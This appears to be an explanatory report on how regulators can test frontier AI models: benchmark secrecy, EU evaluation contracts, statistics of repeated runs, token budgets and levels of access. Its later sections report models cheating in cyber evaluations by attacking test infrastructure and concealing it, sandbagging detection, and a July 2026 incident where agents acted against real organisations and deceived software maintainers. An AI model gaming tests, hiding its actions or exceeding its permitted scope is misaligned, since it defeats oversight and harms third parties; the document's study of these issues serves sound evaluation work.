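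Whether publishing test questions is dangerous depends on what the test measures. If it measures knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, memorised answers make the model look more capable than it is, and the regulator may overestimate the risk. If it measures refusals, memorisation can make the model look safer than it is. A developer could train its model, on purpose or by accident, to refuse the exact requests in AgentHarm, but the model might still agree to harmful requests that haven't been published. A regulator should therefore be most suspicious of open tests when a high score benefits the developer.

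Open tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered about 96% of the harder ARC questions correctly. When the best models all score that high, a test can't distinguish between them, and some of their remaining errors may come from faulty questions. ARC therefore wouldn't help anyone decide which of today's models needs closer supervision. It is still useful for checking that an evaluator has set up Inspect correctly, which may be why it appears in the instructions.

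The third difficulty is that a good test of dangerous knowledge contains some of that knowledge. A detailed question about making a virus more infectious, with the correct answer and an explanation of common mistakes, would help someone who wanted to do it. A realistic exercise in attacking a power station has the same problem.

AISI therefore keeps some of its cyber tests unpublished and uses them alongside public ones. Its parent department, DSIT, has also contracted out work of this kind. The contract notice *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research* describes a plan for a comprehensive set of evaluations to test for abilities that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. The contractor must also write sets of questions and justify the claims that the full set of evaluations is comprehensive and that each evaluation is robust.

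Outsiders would want to read those justifications. If they stay secret along with the questions, a developer whose model fails has to trust that the test was fair, and the public has to trust that the tests are hard to pass. Private tests contain mistakes, as other tests do. AISI could find the cheating in its own cyber tests because its staff had the transcripts, but outsiders can't look for such faults in a test they have never seen.

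A private test may not stay private from the developer of the model being tested. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the institute has to send the questions there. The developer could then keep them, read them and use them in training unless an agreement or a technical arrangement prevents it. Each use of a private test may therefore make the next use less reliable.

Some benchmarks publish their questions but keep some of the answers private. GAIA's creators published all 466 questions and withheld the answers to 300 of them for a public ranking. A developer can see what kind of problem its model will face but can't copy the withheld answers into the training data, although it could pay people to work them out. Abbas and colleagues say that researchers restrict access in different ways, which makes it hard for Inspect Evals to obtain results on the hidden part. They want a trusted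 central body to hold private test sets under one set of rules. A public institute would be well suited to this role if developers and academics trusted it with their questions.

A regulator should use both open and private tasks. Open tasks can show that its staff get the same results as everyone else with the same model and settings, which makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a later finding as incompetence. Private tasks can then supply the evidence about the newest models. For the private tasks, the regulator could publish the scoring rules and a few harmless examples, let an independent expert inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and release old questions after replacing them, if that is safe.

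### What the EU is buying

In its €9.08 million tender, the AI Office asks for roughly this mixture of private and public evaluations. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the value of each lot.

| Lot | Subject | Value | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI |
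| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million | Probably Capgemini, Wavestone and LNE |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million | None identified |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead not identified |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface | €1.08 million | None identified |

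The entry for lot 2 is inferred from the subject. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* that the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone will work with LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory. They will model the risks, build evaluation tools and carry out assessments at the AI Office's request. The news came in November 2026, about three months after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

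The known results only partly match SamuelK's warning that such work usually goes to standard consultants who know the paperwork but not the subject. SamuelK works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts. Lot 1 went to specialists. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* also names three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise and Equistamp for engineering. Capgemini is closer to the consultants SamuelK described, although a national laboratory brings experience of measurement that few AI companies have.

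Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists partners for lot 5, including the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project runs until the end of 2028. Technopolis earlier helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice, so it should know what the code requires but may be slow to notice where the code is wrong.

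For lot 1, SecureBio (2026) says it will fit existing evaluations, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and write new ones for threats that current tests miss. It will also have human experts take tests, so that the AI Office can compare a model's score with theirs. A model's score of 45% on a virology test is hard to interpret without knowing whether experts get 20% or 90%.

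SecureBio already had a contract for biological evaluations with CAISI in the United States. Probably few organisations can write these tests well. Two governments that use the same organisation can compare their results more easily, but they may also share its blind spots. Abbas and colleagues warn of this risk for public repositories, where a mistake in one widely used evaluation can spread through the whole field. Fewer people can find such a mistake when the tests are private.

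Besides supplying questions, the contractors will hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how each kind of harm could come about and to set thresholds for concern, according to the European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*. They will then write a reference procedure for assessing the risk and a template for reporting it. The notice reserves the new evaluation tools for the Commission but does not state the same restriction for the procedure or the template. Publishing those two documents would reveal few of the questions, and a developer like Alder could learn from them how many steps the AI Office thinks a model should be allowed.

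## Making results comparable and repeatable

A language model's output is partly random, so an evaluation's score can change from run to run. In 2025, several public institutes jointly tested two AI agents on 79 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. One agent solved 45 of the exercises on some attempts but not on others, and the other agent did so on 39 (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). If each agent had attempted each exercise only once, about half of the results would have depended partly on luck.

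A regulator that reruns a developer's test will usually get a different score. Before it accuses the developer, it has to check whether chance could explain the gap. If not, the two organisations may have scored the answers differently, given the model different amounts of computing power, or disagreed about what counts as cheating.

### Repeating each question

The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and average the results. If a test has *n* questions and the model attempts each of them *K* times, then

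variance of the score = (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

*B* is the variance between questions, which is large when the model scores much higher on some than on others. *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same question. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the model's true average on questions of this kind.

Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a model gets half of them right 90% of the time and the other half right 30% of the time. Its true average is 60%, *B* is 0.09 and *W* is 0.15. With one attempt per question, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. Five attempts reduce it to 2.4 and ten to 2.3. More attempts could never bring it below 2.1, because the test would still have only 200 questions.

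Abbas and colleagues follow a rule from Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, and repeat the questions until *W*/*K* is much smaller than *B*. To choose *K*, they first run 100 randomly chosen questions ten times each. In the institutes' hacking test, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, much as in the example. UK AISI has also released a free tool, optstop, which keeps running a test where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

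### Comparing two models

A regulator often has to compare two scores, for example when a developer wants to show that its new model is no more dangerous than its last one. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 200 questions once. A gets 124 right (62%) and B gets 112 right (56%).

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 104 | 20 |
| A wrong | 8 | 68 |

The unpaired method uses only the two totals. It combines the standard errors of the two scores:

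SE(unpaired) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

SE(A) is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or 3.4 points, and SE(B) is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 200), or 3.5 points. The standard error of the gap is therefore √(3.4² + 3.5²), or 4.9 points. The 95% interval for the gap is 6 ± 1.96 × 4.9, or about −3.6 to 15.6 points. Because this interval includes zero, the evaluator can't rule out that the models are equally good.

The paired method compares the models question by question. The difference *d* is 1 on the 20 questions that only A got right, −1 on the 8 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 172. Its average is 12/200, which is the same six points. The standard error is now

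SE(paired) = SD(*d*) / √*n*

The standard deviation of *d* is about 0.37, so the standard error is 0.37/√200, or 2.6 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 11.1 points and excludes zero.

The paired interval is narrower because both models answered the same easy and hard questions. The unpaired method doesn't account for this, so its interval allows for the possibility that A was given an easier set. The evaluator would need about 700 questions instead of 200 to get an equally narrow interval with the unpaired method.

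The paired method needs each model's result on every question. Inspect's logs record these results, but a company that publishes only total scores leaves outsiders with the wider confidence interval. The company can then truthfully say that its new model shows no statistically significant increase in a dangerous ability, even when the paired method would have found one. Regulators should therefore ask for the results by question.

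Comparing many models also makes it likely that some differences will look real by chance. If ten models were equally good, about two of the 45 pairwise intervals would still exclude zero. Abbas and colleagues warn that leaderboards showing only average scores present every gap as real.

### Shortening and auditing a test

More questions and more attempts cost more money, but many questions add little information. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that exam designers also use, estimates how much each one adds. In a common version, a model of ability *θ* passes a question with probability

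1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Take a question with a difficulty of 1. If *a* is 2, a model of ability 0 passes 12% of the time and a model of ability 2 passes 88% of the time. If *a* is 0.2, they pass 45% and 55% of the time, so the answer says almost nothing about which model is better.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough if the evaluator chose each one based on the model's earlier answers, which cut the cost by 97–99%.

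The same statistics can help audit a model. A model that deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, may show an unusual pattern of failing easy questions while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could detect naive sandbagging, though a model that faked a consistent level of ability would presumably be harder to catch. They could also detect when a company had changed the model behind its online service. That would be useful to a regulator that wants to know whether customers are still using the model it tested months earlier.

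However, a regulator couldn't replace its whole suite with ten questions. Someone first has to collect question-level results from many models to estimate *a* and *b*, and a developer could more easily train a model on a short list of known questions. The savings also come from safety benchmarks, whereas in the most expensive evaluations, agents work on a small number of long tasks.

### Replaying a published result

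A regulator may also have to check a score published last year. If the model has since changed or is no longer available, running the test again can't settle whether that score was right. The regulator needs the model's original answers and enough information to score them again.

Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, checked whether tasks in a frozen version of Inspect Evals had enough preserved evidence to replay a published claim. Of 129 candidate tasks, they excluded one they had already audited and four that depended on files that could change later. Only 14 of the remaining 124 had enough evidence.

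For seven of those 110 tasks, Qin and Tong hit the gap in a separate random sample of ten. They sorted the other 103 by the first thing that was missing:

- For 47, they could not tie the sources or saved results to a definite version.
- For 35, they could not find saved answers from the models being compared on a common set of questions.
- For 9, the decisions of the AI model that graded the answers were incomplete or not linked to a definite grader.
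- For the other 12, the problem lay elsewhere, such as an unclear definition of the score or no rule for missing results.

People can still run the 110 tasks on today's models, and Qin and Tong say that a missing record is no evidence of a defective benchmark. They searched only the repository and the papers, documentation and other sources it links to. Some authors may have the logs on their own computers, but a regulator would need access to those logs to check a claim against them.

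People can disagree about a result even when they have the evidence. Qin and Tong had already audited AgentDojo, a task that tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. They applied several documented scoring rules to the same saved results. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded under two of those rules. A lower rate is better.

| Scoring rule | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o-mini |
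|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Conditional on usefulness | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |

Gemini beats GPT-4o-mini under the published rule and loses to it under the other, while Claude wins under both. An invented example shows how a ranking can reverse. Attackers try to hijack two agents 100 times each and succeed 20 times with the first and 27 times with the second. The first agent completes its user's job in 25 of its runs, and the attack succeeds in 8 of those, or 32%. The second completes the job in 50 runs, and the attack succeeds in 10 of those, or 20%. The second agent is therefore safer when only runs with a completed job are counted, even though more attacks succeed against it overall.

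Qin and Tong class the usefulness rule as disputed and leave it out of their main analysis, where Gemini stays ahead of GPT-4o-mini. But they accepted both scoring rules for TheAgentCompany, a set of workplace tasks, and the ranking there still depends on the rule. With partial credit, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 36% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 22%. When only fully completed tasks count, Sonnet is ahead, with 5 of the 34 tasks to Haiku's 4. A difference of one task could easily be luck, so a regulator shouldn't conclude much about the models. However, it has to choose the scoring rule before it sees the results, since a developer that chooses afterwards can pick the one that suits it.

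### How much computing to allow

None of these methods would have revealed Alder's mistake. Its model succeeded in 6 of 40 break-ins, which gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 29% for the true success rate. With better tools and 300 steps, the model would have succeeded in 62.5% of them, far above that range. The interval accounts only for chance variation under the conditions Alder chose, and its mistake was in choosing those conditions.

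AISI has since measured how much this matters with real models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The study used Inspect and the same basic agent for all six models, and ran each task five times with feedback and five times without. The models could summarise their earlier work when it got too long and submit up to 999 answers. The table compares the study's token limits with those that published evaluations typically use.

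| Benchmark | Subject | Typical limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
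| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. This is compatible with the small gains on those tasks because published evaluations of them often allow several million tokens already. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual small budget.

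The largest effects appeared in cybersecurity. AISI ran ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. A simulated attack called The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Low token limits cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. It also estimated that the best models could complete cyber tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, progress looked about 60% faster at the higher limit, because newer models make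 better use of the extra tokens. A regulator that kept the low limit for consistency would have underestimated both the danger and how fast it was growing.

McFadyen and colleagues give a rule for deciding when a limit is high enough. They compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

growth = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

A score counts as levelled off here if it grows by less than one point for each tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 61% with 50 million, its score is growing by 1/0.301, or 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so it is still rising. By this measure, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks. Even AISI's own test, with its generous token limit, therefore gives only a lower bound on what the models can do.

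This rule is probably the most useful part of the study for a regulator, because it doesn't set a number that will soon be out of date. METR (2026), an external evaluator, similarly says that a plain score is fine if extra spending hardly changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to take spending into account. If scores on a developer's test are still rising at the token limit, the regulator should ask for the whole curve of scores against tokens and compare models at the same token counts.

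Feedback can matter as much as the token limit. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. In both cases, the model got credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later gave a different one. This scoring rule is reasonable for a break-in, because a criminal soon finds out whether an attack has worked. It is harder to defend for a biology question, where a user with ten answers may have no way to tell which one is correct.

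All this makes thorough testing expensive. On SWE-Bench Pro alone, running 100 tasks with five attempts each and a limit of 30 million tokens per attempt could use 15 billion tokens for one model, with or without feedback. AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, but for now an evaluator has to do the high-budget runs to find out whether the curve has levelled off.

### When a model cheats

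A score can also be too high because the model cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts as cheating any shortcut that lies outside the task or breaks its explicit rules. In a hacking exercise, for example, the model may attack the computer that runs the test, search the internet for the solution or probe the scoring software for the flag.

AISI used a language model to search the records of its cyber tests for such behaviour, and checked this monitor against examples that staff had found by hand. Nobody had told the tested models to cheat, but all five tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which each did so:

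| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these figures as minimums because the monitor may miss cases. The order of the top three means little because the margins of error are wide. The GPT-5.4 figure, for example, comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a margin of about three points either way, even before allowing for repeated attempts at the same task. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks the way a company trains its model matters a good deal.

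In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, so no model could solve it. The model being tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have worked against a less secure system.

When asked, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases.

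Attempts to cheat don't always succeed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score, and it believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, though it can't be certain. Other evaluators may check less, or treat the same behaviour differently. Suppose a model finds the flag in 50 of 100 runs but cheats in 8 of those 50. An evaluator that doesn't check for cheating reports 50%. One that counts the 8 as failures reports 42%, and one that discards them reports 42 out of 92, or about 46%. All three could use the same version of Inspect and the same task, so a standard has to include a rule for scoring runs where the model cheats.

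### When several institutes run the same test

The international network of institutes has tried to find such differences by testing models together. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise, held in November 2024, as a proof of concept led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. A second followed in February 2025. The third, which the network published in July 2025, was the largest so far and the first to focus on agents. Seah and colleagues list participants from every network member except the United States.

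The British institute led the cybersecurity part and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms the AI Office's role. The three bodies tested two open models, called E and F, on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). All three started from the same settings, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each then changed different settings, such as the instructions, the tools, the token limit or the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. This design was better suited to showing which settings matter than to showing whether three institutes get the same score.

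Most of the changes had little effect. For instance, when one of the institutes removed the tool for running Python, the models often ran Python from the command line instead. The choice of benchmark mattered far more, as both models did much worse on Cybench.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and both models' gains had levelled off before 1 million. AISI's later findings seem to contradict this, but they came from different models. Model E often used up its tokens repeating a failed plan, and Model F tended to stop before solving the task. In July 2025 there was good evidence for setting a standard limit of 2.5 million tokens, but within a year that limit would have been too low for the best models.

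Faults in the tests also affected the scores. One Intercode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Seah and colleagues think a stronger model could have worked around many of these problems, but the problems may have lowered the scores, and more for one model than for the other.

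Singapore led the other part of the exercise, which tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information in nine languages. Its institute ran the tests on Moonshot, and people at the participating institutes marked the results. Here the sites differed in ways that nobody had planned:

- Some markers forced unclear cases into pass or fail, while others more readily marked them "not applicable".
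- Markers disagreed about whether some tasks were malicious, such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.
- Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, so the tool failed.

Even for the same runs, the Canadian team reports a 57% pass rate for the first model on the English tasks, while the French team reports 60%. The teams may have treated the unclear cases differently.

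The comparison between languages was also misleading in places. One model seemed to leak less information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected this was because the model was worse at following the attackers' instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

AI graders didn't remove the disagreement. The better of the two differed from human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. In most languages they were too lenient. An institute that used only an AI grader to save money could therefore rate the same agent as safer than an institute that paid people to read the transcripts.

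The exercise's write-up contradicts itself about the effect of temperature, which is the kind of error the exercise was meant to prevent. Its statistical analysis finds that higher temperatures hurt Model E and did not affect Model F. Its list of key findings reverses the two models, and AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter summary, repeats the mistake. The two models also ran with different limits on which words they could choose from, so the same temperature setting was not quite equivalent for both.

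Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few tasks and choosing the best for each model before the full test. Abbas and colleagues generally use the same plain set-up for every model, although they admit that this can favour some models. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have since published common advice in *Best Practice* (2026). A regulator probably needs to run its most important tests both ways. A fixed set-up lets it compare this year's model with last year's, and a tuned one gives a better idea of what a determined criminal could get out of the new model.

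## Getting access to models and keeping it

The British, Australian and EU teams in the 2025 hacking exercise didn't need anyone's permission to test models E and F, because both were open. The most capable models usually run only on their developers' computers. Even an institute with Inspect, a good set of private tasks and a sensible rule for token limits can't test such a model until the developer gives it access.

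If the institute relied on testing open models, it would learn about a dangerous ability months after the leading companies' customers had it, which is too late to affect a release. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### What each level of access reveals

Access to a closed model comes in several forms, and each supports a different conclusion.

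| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product that customers use | How the model and its safeguards behave together |
| Early release | The model, or a nearly finished version, before customers have it | Whether there is a problem while the developer can still fix it |
| Safeguards removed | A version without the filters that block dangerous requests | What the model could do for someone who got past the filters |
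| Reasoning traces | The text the model writes while it works on a problem | Why it failed, and sometimes whether it noticed the test or planned to cheat |
| Internals | Activations (numbers the model computes as it works) or weights (numbers it learned in training) | Whether it processes tests differently from real use, and what further training brings out |

A developer can grant early release without the deeper levels of access, or the reverse, because early release only affects when evaluators get the model. For example, a developer might hand over a model a month before release with every safeguard switched on.

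Evaluators can easily misread results from the public interface. Suppose an institute reruns Alder's 40 break-ins with better tools and 300 steps, but as an ordinary customer. Alder's filters stop 30 of the attempts. In the other 10, the model succeeds at its usual rate of 62.5%, or about 6 times, which matches the number Alder reported. The institute would seem to have confirmed Alder's result, even though a short step limit lowered Alder's count and the filters lowered the institute's.

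Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and its filters block some harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. Mythos has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users can get it. If Fable scores poorly on a hacking test, the model may lack the skill, or a filter may have blocked the request. A regulator needs to know about both the skill and the filters, because a criminal may get around the filters or steal the model.

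Evaluators with early access may be testing a model that the developer is still changing. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* covers tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Evaluators who test a snapshot should repeat at least a few of the tests on the released model.

Reasoning traces can help explain what a score leaves unclear, such as whether an agent gave up or ran out of ideas. They are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for most of its cheating in AISI's cyber tests.

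An evaluator with access to activations can look for a pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, then check for the same pattern during a test of dangerous abilities. An institute that holds the weights can do much more. It can run the model on its own machines, so its private questions never reach the developer, and it can repeat the test after the developer has withdrawn the model. It can also train the model further to see whether a suspiciously low score rises sharply. But anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model, so developers have good reason to refuse, and an institute would have to show that it could keep the weights safe.

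### Access by invitation

AISI planned from the start to test models both before and after release, as AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* set out soon after the institute opened. It has no legal power to insist on this. In late 2024 it published joint pre-release evaluations with its American counterpart, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. Its later arrangements with the large developers are also voluntary or take the form of partnerships:

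- **Anthropic and OpenAI:** In September 2025, AISI described continuing voluntary work with both companies on the security of their models.
- **Google DeepMind:** In December 2025, the two organisations expanded their partnership with a memorandum of understanding on research.
- **Microsoft:** In May 2026, AISI announced joint work on evaluating high-risk abilities, testing safeguards and making society more resilient.

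In two years of testing, the AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated more than 30 models. AISI says developers keep coming back because its evaluations are rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real risks. That may be true, but companies also benefit in other ways. State evaluators can draw on national security information that a company doesn't have, as AISI pointed out in 2024. A company can also tell customers that a government has tested its model, and cooperation presumably makes a binding law look less urgent.

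A developer in a voluntary arrangement can refuse to share a model, share it late, or leave its safeguards on. Sometimes the public doesn't learn which model did badly. Raconteur once counted only two detailed evaluations that AISI had published, alongside results for 22 models that AISI did not name. All 22 were vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, but those results wouldn't help a hospital choose between two of the models. AISI has since published several evaluations of named models.

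The arrangement failed its first serious political test in September 2026, after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the company had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Ruberry (2026) describes in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

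Later that month, news broke that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the news broke. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI would not get to test these models.

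The White House then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Neither the companies nor the administration had confirmed it at the time. But on 1 December, AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards disabled, so it clearly had deep access again by then.

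AISI could still test some models in between. Fable 5.1 was on general sale, so the institute could in principle have tested it as a customer, and on 28 September it published a study of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations. With Mythos 5.1, it lost early access and the version with looser safeguards, the two levels of access that matter most for a warning before release. This loss did not depend on any wrongdoing by AISI or the British government. A British law requiring access might not have prevented it, because a company facing conflicting demands from that law and the White House could have kept the model out of Britain.

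### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice turns some of this goodwill into a commitment. Appendix 3.4 requires developers to give the people who run evaluations adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards, the model's reasoning and its activations. A developer that follows the code therefore can't rely on the public interface for every test. But people can still disagree about what counts as "adequate", as they can about "state of the art".

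The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of enough time, which is plenty for running most tests. In AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a dozen attempts one after another might take less than a week. But evaluators spend much of their time on other work, such as building the test, checking that the tasks can be solved and reading the transcripts. If they find a fault in the third week, they have to fix it and start again with a few days left.

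Appendix 3.5 requires developers to bring in independent external evaluators as well as running their own tests. A developer can skip outside testing only if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

The exception for similar models could undo much of the rule, because the developer makes the comparison. Alder could run its 30-step test on its old and new models, find six successes for each, and conclude that the new one is no more dangerous. Its faulty test would then have let it avoid the outside test that might have exposed the fault. The AI Office should insist that developers make these comparisons using a test that an outsider has checked.

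Shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, it was still unclear which evaluators counted as independent and qualified. The European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts in June for advice on both points and announced a workshop for mid-July, less than three weeks before the powers took effect. A developer hiring an evaluator that summer had to guess what the Office would accept.

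The appendices also leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. An American company could hire an American firm, give it everything the code asks for, and still send nothing to a public institute in London or Paris. The AI Office has a separate route, because Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, demand access for that purpose, and fine a developer that refuses. AISI has no similar power to compel access. The Commission's power is meant for cases where the developer's own information falls short or there are signs of a systemic risk, so it works better as a threat than as a means of routine testing.

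### Evaluators inside the companies

Some private organisations now have closer access to developers than any public institute does. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

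| Arrangement | Who grants access | What the developer can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's agreements | The developer | The model, early access or the version without safeguards |
| External evaluators under the EU code | The developer, which also picks the evaluator | Outside testing altogether, if an exception applies |
| METR at Anthropic | The developer | Narrow parts of a report, but not the whole report |
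| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | The developer, within an agreed scope | Confidential information; it can also request a delay in publishing |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish, so the terms for METR are the best on offer there.

An evaluator inside a company can learn things that even full access to the model wouldn't reveal. At Alder, an inside evaluator could have asked why the engineers stopped each attempt after 30 steps, and whether anybody had tried a longer run and dropped it. AISI would have received the finished model and perhaps a copy of the test.

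But METR is in a weaker position than bank examiners. A bank can't send its examiners away, and they answer to a public authority that can act on what they find. METR answers to its own board and works at Anthropic at the company's invitation. It also can't use secret government information about threats in its tests. Private evaluators' funding raises further questions about their independence.

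Private evaluators had one practical advantage in 2026, which was access to a model that AISI didn't get. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* cites the results to support its view that the model poses a low risk in automated AI research. The results are useful evidence, but they concern a different danger from the cyberattacks AISI specialises in. If governments keep shutting out each other's institutes, private evaluators may become the only outsiders with access to every leading model, and the standard would then probably follow their methods.

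### The incident of July 2026

An institute also has to handle its access responsibly. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system that was running a cyber evaluation. Since 25 July, some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute stopped all related tests within about an hour.

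In the evaluation, agents attempted a security challenge in a simulated network. AISI was comparing an existing network with a new one. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts, and staff later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

| Model | Attempts | Attempts with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
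| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with a public software project and deceive its maintainers, one of whom rejected the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was alert.

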